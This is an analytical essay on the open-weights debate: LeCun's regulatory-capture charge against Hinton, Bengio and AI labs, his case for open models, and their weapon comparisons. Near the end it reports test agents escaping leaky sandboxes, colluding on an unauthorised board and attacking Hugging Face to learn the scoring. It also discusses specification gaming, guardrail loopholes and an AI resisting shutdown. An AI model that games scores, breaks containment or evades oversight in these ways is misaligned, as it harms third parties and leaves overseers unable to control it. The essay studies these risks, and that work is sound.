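Later research on AI companies has similar findings. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. LeCun's complaint could fit the last category if the stressed goal is preventing extinction. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems governments take up. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin examined 100 articles from around the negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits, and counted 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. Fitting a pattern is a reason for suspicion, but on its own it falls well short of the test that Carpenter and Moss propose.

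In 2023 there was therefore some evidence that incumbents wanted rules that would burden open models. Most of it came from one company's testimony, and that company was also trying to weaken the most important AI law then in preparation.

### Whether warnings lead to rules that shut out rivals

Warnings seem to move politicians, but it is less clear that warnings of extinction did so in 2023. At the May hearing, senators asked mostly about elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children. Several said they wanted to act early because Congress had failed to regulate social media. That regret would have led them to want AI rules even if Hinton and Bengio had kept quiet.

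By the summer of 2026, fear of AI was having a more direct effect. The Trump administration had championed deregulation, but in July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that worries about cyberattacks had led it to intervene twice against the newest closed models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The same month, the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the immediate cause as Kimi K3, a free download from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that rivalled the best American models. Alarm about dangerous AI had brought open models close to a ban, as LeCun had predicted. But it had also taken products made by the supposed beneficiaries off the market, which those companies can hardly have planned.

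Officials may also unknowingly write rules that suit the leading companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this could happen because policymakers know they lack expertise and ask those who have it, who in AI are largely the dominant companies.

The argument that regulation favours large firms rests on fixed costs. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes that much of the cost of compliance does not grow with the size of the business. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends half. An exemption for small developers, of the sort Altman suggested, removes much of this problem.

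But LeCun's charge conflates being small with being open. Meta could afford any plausible compliance department, but it could not perform duties that are impossible for any publisher of weights, such as watching how people use a model or withdrawing it after release. Such rules would burden open release by companies of any size, and an exemption for small firms would not help Meta.

It is also unclear how much the rules would add to the control a few companies would have anyway, since few can afford to train a frontier model under any law. But Kimi K3 suggests that the field had not closed to competitors by 2026, three years after the warnings began. This is weak evidence about LeCun's forecast, because the United States had not adopted the licensing system he feared.

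The premise about which outcome is worse carries most of the weight. Let p be the amount by which a rule lowers the probability of catastrophe, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the harm from concentrating the industry. Leaving other costs and benefits aside, the rule is worth having if

p × L > C

LeCun compared the risk of an AI catastrophe to that of an asteroid strike, so he puts its probability close to zero and thinks the harm from concentrating power easily outweighs the expected loss. Bengio also thinks that harm is large, and has called concentration of power the number two problem, but he gives the expected loss from a catastrophe far more weight. Someone who accepted everything LeCun says about the companies would still have to decide how dangerous the models are before rejecting the rules.

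Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" when special interests have made a regulation worse but the public is still better off with it than without it. In such cases, they think the remedy is to keep the regulation and reduce the special interests' influence on it. For AI, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* recommends building technical expertise in government and civil society, and providing funding that does not come from the industry.

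### Meta's reasons for openness

LeCun made his charge while working for Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, which had its own interest in the outcome. Mark Zuckerberg openly described that interest in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter of July 2024. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its apps depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run, and recalled that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little revenue. He wrote that closed developers lobbied governments against open source partly because they did sell access.

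The four premises also apply to Meta with little change. A company in Meta's position would like governments to believe that open models are safe, and a famous scientist who says so helps it, even if he is sincere. If Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping OpenAI, LeCun was helping Meta in much the same way.

The company's commitment later wavered. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its new flagship model, without releasing the weights. In July 2026 it signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a public letter against restricting open models. Meta's openness evidently depended on circumstances, probably including commercial ones. That is a reason to discount the company's promises about future releases, but it does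 not weaken the arguments for openness that LeCun had made on its behalf.

Forlini points out that other signatories of the letter had interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and benefits if those are cheap. OpenAI also signed, possibly because it did not want the government to decide which models companies may offer. Whatever its reasons, its signature is hard to reconcile with the idea that closed developers as a group want open models banned.

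### What a motive can show

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warning about house fires, but the danger is real. Finding out whether released models are dangerous requires examining the models, and neither OpenAI's income nor Meta's affects the result.

Motive matters when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. Probability theory gives a way to say how much:

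odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and an independent expert then warns that it is. If the expert would give that warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, the listener's estimate should rise to about 31%. If the warning comes instead from a company that would issue it 90% of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%. A self-interested warning may be worthless as testimony, but it is not evidence of safety, and LeCun's posts sometimes read as though it were.

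The discount should be largest for claims outsiders cannot check, such as a developer's account of unpublished tests or its forecast of what its next model will do, and small for experiments other researchers can repeat. The discount also applies to reassurances, so Meta's statements that its models were safe to release deserve the same treatment as OpenAI's warnings. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, because the speaker would be unlikely to make it without believing it.

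Impressions of sincerity carry a little weight. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI who was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was very apparent.

### Two departures

Two of the three laureates left large technology companies during these years, which gives a rough test of whether their employers' interests explained their views. If they had held those views because of their salaries, the views might have shifted once the salaries stopped.

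Hinton left Google before he began to warn freely about AI, so he could have gained little from rules that protected the company. His departure weakens the broadest version of the charge, which he attributed to Ng, that big technology companies created the extinction scare. It does not weaken LeCun's version, because a scientist with no stake can still provide arguments that a lobbyist will use. It is also not evidence about the motives of Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who kept their jobs.

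LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to found a company, now called AMI Labs. He chairs the company, which works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta put more and more effort into them. His views on open models and on the people who warn about them did not soften after he left. By then Zuckerberg had become more guarded about open release, so it seems unlikely that LeCun had simply been repeating Meta's line.

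LeCun's departure is also only a partial test. He went from one AI company to another, and AMI Labs competes for money and researchers with the companies he criticises. He had also defended his position in public for years, and people seldom abandon such positions, whoever pays them. Still, the two departures make it harder to attribute either man's opinion to his employer.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

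Shortly before he announced his departure, LeCun made the charge to a United States senator. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut responded with alarm on X, calling for AI regulation to be made a national priority at once. LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said these people were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open-source models.

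Anthropic's account relied heavily on its own records, so its commercial motive was a fair reason for caution. But LeCun's reply did not show that the account was wrong. It also fitted the incident poorly, because the hackers had used a closed model and Murphy had called for regulation of AI in general. If the report was accurate, it showed that keeping weights private does not prevent serious misuse, and a company seeking a ban on open models would be unlikely to invent evidence of that. It also showed that the developer of a closed model can notice an attack and shut the accounts, which favours Anthropic's side.

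Better evidence for the charge arrived in the summer of 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a proposal for regulating frontier models within a five-week period. Axios compared the three. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block releases from the day the agency opened. Hassabis preferred a standards body paid for by the industry and supervised by the government, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become mandatory for entering the market. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States, like the International Atomic Energy Agency in design, which would certify countries and companies and could use access to frontier models as leverage.

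All three plans targeted only the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. But Axios also noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis's plan looks the most exposed to capture, since the companies under review would fund the reviewer. A less sinister explanation for the timing is that the government had just restricted or delayed the companies' products with improvised measures, and a company in that position may want predictable rules whether or not they hurt anyone else.

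On Sunday 22 November 2026, three days after Anthropic's initial public offering, LeCun attacked Amodei by name on X in reply to a video of Amodei's Senate testimony from July 2023, at the hearing where Bengio also appeared. Amodei had told the senators that developers can no longer monitor or withdraw a model once they release its weights. LeCun wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and that Amodei wanted to stay in control. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reported that the post with the video had nearly a million views by the next morning.

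This went further than anything LeCun had said in 2023 about Hinton, Bengio or even Altman, because it alleged that Amodei exaggerated on purpose. LeCun offered no evidence of what Amodei privately believed, and his other remarks suggest that Amodei believed his own warnings. In October 2026 he had called Amodei "deluded" about AI risk, and in November he said that Anthropic effectively belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI, and which he called "a messianic cult".

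Amodei had not answered publicly by 25 November, but he had addressed the substance of the charge in a blog post on 27 July explaining why Anthropic had not signed the letter on open weights. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called a ban protectionist and ineffective, and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China and a crackdown on companies that train their models by copying the outputs of other models.

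That answers the claim that Anthropic has asked for open models to be made illegal, and LeCun's post cited no such request. It does not fully answer the worry about competition. The measures on chips and copying would hurt Chinese developers, who make some of the strongest open-weight models competing with Anthropic's. A test that is the same for everyone would also be harder for open models to pass. If a closed model fails, its developer can add safeguards to the service and try again, but people who download an open model can remove its safeguards, so its developer might never be able to pass. LeCun would see that difference as a barrier to entry, while Amodei sees it as the reason to have the test. Deciding between these views requires finding out what people can do with a dangerous model once they have the weights.

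## LeCun's case for open models

LeCun's arguments for open release were separate from his claim about lobbying, which, even if true, would not make open release a good idea. He presented most of them to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the quarrel on X, and developed them in interviews over the following months.

LeCun asked for less openness than his posts might suggest. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI and called open sharing one way to start addressing both, but he denied that "every model can or should be open sourced". In the official record, *Open Hearing* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2024), Senator Ossoff asked whether he wanted Congress to require openness. LeCun said it should "certainly not be mandated" but should not be "regulated out of existence" either.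 He wanted the basic models to be open and was content for companies to sell closed products built on them.

His case comes down to four claims. A person could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

### Who controls the assistants

LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. At the hearing he said that in perhaps a decade or two, everyone would have something like a senator's staff, made up of AI assistants that might be smarter than the person they work for. Such a system would in effect hold all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he told Ossoff. He repeated his October warning in December 2023, in CBS News' *Some experts push for transparency, open sourcing in AI development*, this time about a few companies controlling people's "information diet".

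LeCun gave a fuller explanation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that no assistant can be unbiased, because people disagree about what counts as bias, and that societies therefore need many assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. Only a few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, but if some release the weights, anyone can fine-tune a version for a particular language or set of values. He mentioned a project, funded by a founder of the Indian company Infosys, to make Llama 2 speak all 22 of India's official languages. He also mentioned a former colleague who wanted to bring medical information to people in Senegal, where doctors are scarce, in the languages they speak.

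LeCun compared the result to Wikipedia. He told the senators that no single company knows every language and culture, so a very wide range of people would have to contribute to the assistants' knowledge, as volunteers do to Wikipedia. The Decoder reported that he made the same comparison in his posts that October.

Wikipedia works differently from an open-weight model. A volunteer's correction to an article reaches the next reader, but fine-tuning Llama 2 changes only the copy of the person who does it. Everyone starts from a model trained on data that Meta chose. LeCun told the committee that the weights are the expensive part, which "only large companies" could produce at the time. Bengio made this an objection in 2024, writing in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the computing cost of the most advanced systems was growing exponentially. Very few organisations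 would probably be able to train them, he argued, and those few would have immense power whether or not they published the results.

Open release disperses some power. A hospital or ministry that holds a model's weights can keep using them after the developer raises its prices or closes down, and can change model behaviour it dislikes. But it still depends on the developer for the next model. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in 2026, LeCun recalled that Meta's leaders had debated weekly whether to open Llama 2, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Less than three years after Llama 2 came out, Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark.

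Open weights also make it possible to build rival assistants, but they do little to get those assistants to users. One of LeCun's own examples was Meta's smart glasses, which come with the assistant that Meta put in them.

Bengio shares the worry about concentrated power but proposed a different remedy. Governments would force the few organisations that can build such systems to share control with outside interests, disclose what the systems can do, and admit trustworthy researchers under conditions that stop them from copying the code. Outsiders would then have a say in decisions about the systems without the weights being released. Unlike LeCun's approach, this requires governments that are willing to act.

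LeCun's later answer to the cost problem is Project Tapestry. He started it after leaving Meta, together with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open AI. Each participant would train a copy of a shared model on its own data and computers, then send the others only the resulting weights, not the data. The group would combine the weights, for instance by averaging them, and start the next round from the result. Such a model would fit the Wikipedia comparison much better than Llama does, since outsiders would help decide what it learns. LeCun said he had been promoting the idea for almost three years but had failed to persuade Meta's leadership. A first workshop, in Paris in May 2026, drew participants from India, Japan, Kazakhstan and several European countries, among others. LeCun did not mention any model the project had finished training.

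### Linux and the many eyes

LeCun also argued that openness makes AI safer, citing the history of software. In his written testimony, he pointed out that the internet runs on open-source programs such as the operating system Linux and the web server Apache. At the hearing, he said that the internet's infrastructure had started out commercial and that open platforms had won because they were safer, more secure and easier to customise.

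In a review of open software, a programmer reads the code, finds the faulty line and proposes a correction. Other programmers check the correction, the project's maintainers publish a new version, and users install it.

Model weights have some of the same advantages, since outsiders can test them, adapt them and study the network's internals. Bengio accepted much of this in 2024. He wrote that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety for now, because it let academics do safety research and existing systems did not seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

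But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, so a tester who finds a request that gets a dangerous answer can't point to a faulty line. Fixing the problem usually means more training, which can change the model's behaviour elsewhere. LeCun came close to conceding this. Llama's code is the part of the release that most resembles Linux, but he told the senators that it was "very simple and not particularly innovative" and that the weights were what interested people.

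Updates also work differently. A company that runs Linux wants the latest security fix because the flaw it repairs endangers the company. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software doesn't want a version that refuses, and can keep the old one. The Linux comparison therefore mostly fails for faults that help users harm others, though it holds for faults that harm the users themselves.

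LeCun answered such worries by describing Meta's precautions with Llama 2. The company removed the most toxic material from the training data. A group separate from the developers spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave, and friendly hackers attacked it at the Def Con security conference. Meta also offered rewards for reporting weaknesses, and LeCun said feedback was arriving constantly. He added that open language models had existed for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". That was a reasonable point about the models of 2023, but it provides little evidence about stronger ones.

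Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified beside him, partly accepted the comparison. Ding thought open source made sense for basic internet protocols but was less convinced that it suited powerful models, which are further from that layer. He said that a developer offering a model through its own service can set rules for its use, and that OpenAI, for example, did not let developers in China use ChatGPT. He also mentioned a proposal by Toby Shevlane, a former colleague, that laboratories let outside researchers study snapshots of a model taken during training. This would provide much of the extra scrutiny without a public download, but the developer would choose the researchers unless a regulator did.

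Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, was suspicious of Meta on most points but supported LeCun's case for openness. He said users had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards with very little effort, and argued that openness would allow more friendly hackers to look for flaws.

### Limited models and obedient successors

LeCun's confidence about releasing models owed a good deal to his low opinion of them. He told Fridman that intelligent beings understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that language models did none of these or did them only in a very primitive way. He compared the way they write, one word at a time, to a distracted person answering an easy question without thinking. At the hearing he had been blunter: "Current LLMs are not capable of planning. They're not capable of reasoning." (LLMs are large language models.)

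He supported this with an estimate of how much a child sees. A large language model trained on about 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10^15 bytes

By these figures, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model, nearly all of it without language. Fridman objected that text is far more compressed than vision, so a byte of text may carry more information than a byte of visual data. LeCun replied that the world is much richer than what people can express in words. He expected building the systems he had in mind to take "at least a decade and probably much more".

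He agreed with critics who said that language models could not be controlled. His answer was to replace them with what he called objective-driven AI, systems that would be "controllable and safe by design", as he put it in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed. LeCun (2023) listed the parts in slides from July of that year, and *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes how they fit together:

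1. A configurator prepares the other parts for the task.
2. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
3. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. A world model predicts the states those actions would lead to.
5. A cost module scores the predicted states. Part of the score is the "intrinsic cost", which engineers write in and which, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, training cannot alter. The rest comes from a critic, a trained network that estimates the intrinsic cost further into the future.
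6. The actor changes the proposed actions until the total cost is as low as it can find. The system acts, observes what happened and plans again.

A short-term memory keeps a record of past states and their costs. The safety of the scheme lies in the scoring. In simplified form, the system looks for the actions that minimise

total cost = goal cost + λ × guardrail cost

where λ sets how heavily a broken rule counts. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup and each second costs one point. The short route takes 10 seconds but passes a toddler on the floor, and the guardrail adds 100 points for that. The long route takes 14 seconds. The robot compares 110 with 14 and goes the long way round, every time, without anyone having trained it on toddlers and cups.

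The example also shows how the scheme could fail. If the world model does not predict that the toddler will crawl into the way, the short route scores 10 and the robot takes it. The rule may also have a loophole, which was Bengio's concern in 2024. He considered a system with a main goal G and an approximate safety specification S. When G is easy to achieve under every reading of S, there is no problem. When it is hard, the system has to search for a solution, and the search will tend to find readings that follow the letter of S but not its spirit, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. Ding gave the senators the example of a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to crash the boat because crashing scored more points.

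LeCun told Fridman that there would be no mathematical proof that the guardrails were safe, and that engineers would find mistakes and correct them, as they had over decades with jet engines. He thought it "ridiculous" to suppose that slight mistakes in the guardrails would kill everyone. The jet engine comparison assumes that early failures are small and that someone can take the systems out of use while engineers fix them.

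For open release, though, the biggest difficulty is that anyone with the whole system on a private computer can set λ to zero. Training doesn't change the intrinsic cost, but an owner can edit it. LeCun told Fridman that developers could put guardrails in open systems too, as a minimum on which everyone agreed, and that communities could add their own. But while the design might make a closed system much safer, it would make an open one safe only if the owner chose to keep the guardrails.

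Parts of the scheme have since worked in the laboratory. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) describes a system that proposes several plans, predicts their effects and picks the one that scores best. The design allows for penalties that would enforce safety rules, but the work does not yet show that such rules would hold in a system much more capable than its makers.

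### What language models did next

Meanwhile, language models improved faster than LeCun had led the senators to expect. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of models, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published in November 2026, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involved software. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

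The results in mathematics were more striking. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how waves focus that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In December Anthropic posted a paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample.

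These things require reasoning and planning in any ordinary sense of the words, so LeCun's flat statements of 2023 and 2024 were wrong. He has a partial defence. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) says that some newer systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, and that these "are no longer pure LLMs". LeCun had earlier named this kind of search as one of the things missing. He also points out that a computer can check a program or a proof automatically, which gives the system unlimited reliable feedback that most subjects lack. By June 2026 he was saying that language models were smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics.

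This position is narrower than the earlier one, and in one respect it already looks too narrow, since METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. LeCun had told the senators that systems able to plan in the real world would probably arrive over the next decade and would be "very different" from existing ones. Developers instead got much of the way there by adding search and further training to language models. Bengio came closer in 2024, when he guessed that the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players at the board game Go.

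Other parts of LeCun's forecast stand. He said that language models would not give anyone a robot that could clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and in June 2026 he could still say that there were no domestic robots. METR's tasks are mostly done at a keyboard, and a model that succeeds half the time is not yet dependable. LeCun also said that human-level intelligence would take "at least a decade", a period that runs until 2034.

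LeCun's case for release needs more than the claim that language models will never match people in general. Even if that claim is right, a model does not have to understand dishwashers to break into a computer, so it would be unsafe to assume that a model with the programming skills models have in 2026 is too dumb to be dangerous.

### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun expects that if dangerous people get capable models, everyone else will stop them. He admitted he was "recycling" an old joke when he told the senators that a good guy with AI beats a bad guy with AI. He added that there are far more good people, with more education and resources. As evidence, he said that attempts to spread terrorist propaganda or corrupt elections on social networks had met with countermeasures that relied heavily on AI.

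He told Fridman that a hostile government's propaganda system would first have to get past its target's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat it as spam. If an AI system went rogue, he said, "my smart AI police" would deal with it. He did not expect any side to get far enough ahead to strike first, because breakthroughs spread quickly in AI. Other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo within three months, he said.

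Bengio answered this argument in July 2024, in a passage about people who see open-source AI as the solution. He first questioned whether a good owner guarantees a good AI, since a system may acquire goals its owner never intended, such as keeping itself switched on because it cannot finish its task otherwise. Ding had made much the same point to the senators when he said that everybody in the boat race was trying to do the right thing.

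He then questioned whether a majority of good AIs would defeat a minority of bad ones. That depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than it helps those who defend against them. Numbers settle the matter only if the two jobs are about equally hard. Suppose defenders stop 99% of attacks. Out of 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

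1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A spam filter can miss a few messages without much harm, because one bad message does little damage and the filter can learn from it. A defence that stops 99% of attacks is close to useless, however, if the first attack to succeed kills on a large scale. Bengio pointed out that a rogue AI could choose the kind of attack that most favoured the attacker.

Bengio's main example was biological weapons. An attacker can develop one in secret and release it all at once. The disease then spreads exponentially while the defenders are still looking for a cure, so they may be too late even if they have good intentions and far greater laboratory resources. Bengio thought that people had seldom used such weapons in war because the attackers are human too. They may catch the disease themselves, and even if they have a cure, the pathogen can mutate. An AI system with the goal of eliminating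 humanity would not have this reason to hold back.

A few months earlier, LeCun had told Fridman that studies increasingly suggested that language models gave no real help with bioweapons to someone who already had a search engine and a library. He said that the hard part was the laboratory work, which no list of instructions could replace, and that not even countries had used bioweapons, because they could not protect their own populations. That last claim is not quite true, since the Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War. Bengio's reply is strong on the point about self-protection, at least for a rogue AI. It is weaker on the laboratory work, since a system without hands would need robots or human helpers.

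Bengio also objected to releasing the weights themselves. He granted that people can misuse closed systems too, but argued that attackers find weaknesses more easily in a system they can take apart, and that its developer cannot repair copies already in circulation. Someone could also fine-tune a released model in ways that bring out dangerous abilities. He cited a study from EPFL, a Swiss university, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people when it had seen the Facebook page of the person it was addressing, and asked what a system would do after training on millions of such conversations. That bears directly on LeCun's spam filter argument, which assumes that the defending assistant never loses to the attacking system. Bengio asked who should decide when a model had become too dangerous to release, and thought that in a democracy governments should decide, not chief executives.

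Even if LeCun is right about the balance, his argument does not obviously favour open models, because good people outnumber bad ones whether the weights are open or closed. Open release gives both sides the same technology, whereas a developer that screened its customers carefully could give the defenders something better. To justify open release, LeCun must add that nobody should trust a few companies to choose the good guys. He does believe that, but this is his argument about concentrated power, and the claim about good and bad AI adds little to it.

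### The printing press and the leaky sandbox

On 23 June 2026 LeCun gave the keynote at a United Nations conference on open-source AI in New York (Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*). Bengio had been there a week earlier to discuss the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. LeCun said that his message had changed little since he addressed the Security Council 18 months before. He called open platforms "the direction of history" and said that the dangers cited against them, such as cyberattacks and recipes for bioweapons, were very widely overstated. In the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he compares restricting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and calls it "medieval obscurantism". He would use the same phrase against Amodei in November.

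The comparison with the printing press fits LeCun's argument about information well, because a government that restricts who may run a model also restricts who may read, ask and publish. It fits the argument about danger less well. A press only copies what somebody has written, while the AI agents of 2026 (models that do long tasks by themselves) could both write and carry out an attack on a computer system.

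Some of them did so the following month. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, the website from which most people download open-weight models. LeCun told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames the people in charge: "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." The company had meant to confine them in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, "but the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed".

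METR investigated the break-in and published its findings in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* The findings support LeCun on the sandboxes. Containment had plainly failed, since about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board.

They fit badly with LeCun's other remark. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, yet about 700 of them joined in. METR concluded that their main motive was apparently to find out how the test was scored. In a sense they were doing what their training had rewarded, getting high scores, but this is the same problem as Ding's boat and Bengio's loophole on a much larger scale. OpenAI was also, in LeCun's terms, one of the good guys, a company running a security test on its own systems, and its good intentions did not carry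 over to the agents.

The agents belonged to a closed developer, so the incident is no evidence that keeping weights private prevents accidents. However, only one company had to fix its sandbox. If the weakness lies in the sandboxes, as LeCun says, releasing the weights of such a model would leave everyone who downloads it responsible for securing their own sandbox, including people who don't want to use one.

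## Hinton's and Bengio's case for withholding powerful models

Hinton and Bengio object to releasing the weights of the most powerful models, and both usually justify this by comparing them to weapons. The comparison contains a real argument, mostly about cost, but it leaves out some differences that support LeCun's position.

### Nuclear weapons at Radio Shack

In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, Hinton gave a lecture in Cambridge. Tech Monitor reported him saying afterwards that open source was dangerous because it "enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published on 24 June, two days after the Munk Debate, Bengio quoted him asking, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" Bengio quoted another version to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July, "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear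 bombs?" Hinton made the same comparison on X that October, when he sarcastically proposed open-sourcing nuclear weapons.

Hinton gave the best-known version of the argument on 9 February 2024, at a conference of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. He said that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reported that he urged regulators to concentrate on closing off large language models. He also said that there was too much money behind AI for anyone to slow it down, and gave this as his reason for not signing the pause letter. In 2023 he had given a different reason, his reluctance to criticise Google before he resigned. He may be so insistent on controlling who holds the weights because it is one of the few measures left if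 nobody can slow the technology down.

Model weights are more like enriched uranium than a finished bomb. Stuart Russell, who testified beside Bengio in July 2023, used the uranium comparison. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, with a label advising customers not to keep more than a few ounces in one place. If a customer bought several pounds and made a bomb, he said, the label would not free the company from liability.

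The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, is hard to get. Producing it takes industrial plants that almost no one but a government can build, so governments can keep bombs away from criminals largely by guarding this one ingredient.

Hinton argued in August 2024 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that training the model is the expensive part of AI. He called the release of weights "crazy" because criminals can take them and fine-tune them. *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024) puts the cost of training a large model at upwards of $100 million, far more than most criminal groups could spend. Bengio had given the senators the same figure and said that adapting a finished model was "very cheap" by comparison. If adaptation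 cost $10,000, a hypothetical figure, release would cut a group's cost of obtaining its own dangerous model from $100 million to $10,000, because the company would already have paid for the training.

Hinton repeated the point in December 2024, a few days before he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says AI will soon make it relatively easy to design something like Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He adds that releasing weights makes this much easier.

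In the Facebook thread of October 2023, Bengio compared LeCun's position to the view that everyone should be free to own a machine gun. In July 2024 he asked whether scientists who had the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus should publish it. He said the underlying question, whether freely shared knowledge is always good, was painful for him.

### Where a model differs from a weapon

LeCun replied to Hinton on X that AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not to wipe out cities. That is true of its purpose, but the danger of a tool depends on what people can do with it, and the designer's intentions are only a rough guide to that. Engineers design passenger jets to carry people, and governments still restrict who may fly them. Bengio (2023) used that example, alongside security clearances, in his written evidence to the Senate, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. He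 also wrote that an AI system trained on molecular biology data can help design a medicine or a biological weapon, depending on the user.

LeCun's objection is much better as a point about what the public would lose. Restricting a useful model takes something away from the students, hospitals and small companies that would have used it, whereas a ban on private nuclear weapons deprives the public of nothing, and few civilians need a machine gun. Hinton's comparisons leave out this loss, so they can show that some things are too dangerous to sell in a shop, but not how much danger would justify withholding something as useful as a language model.

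Bengio wrote in his FAQ that existing AI systems that are neither superhuman nor general-purpose are safe, though not always fair or accurate. The only systems he wanted to limit access to were superhuman ones that nobody had shown to be safe. He told the senators that open source was dangerous for only "a tiny minority" of code.

The comparison with enriched uranium also does not account well for defence. A neighbour who uses AI to secure a computer may protect other people, since attackers often use one machine to reach the next, whereas enriched uranium in a neighbour's garage makes no one safer. Bengio accepts that AI can help with defence, and his FAQ lists pathogen detection, cybersecurity and fraud tracking. He adds that defenders need trustworthy AI, which researchers do not yet know how to build, and that he would not rely on AI defences alone.

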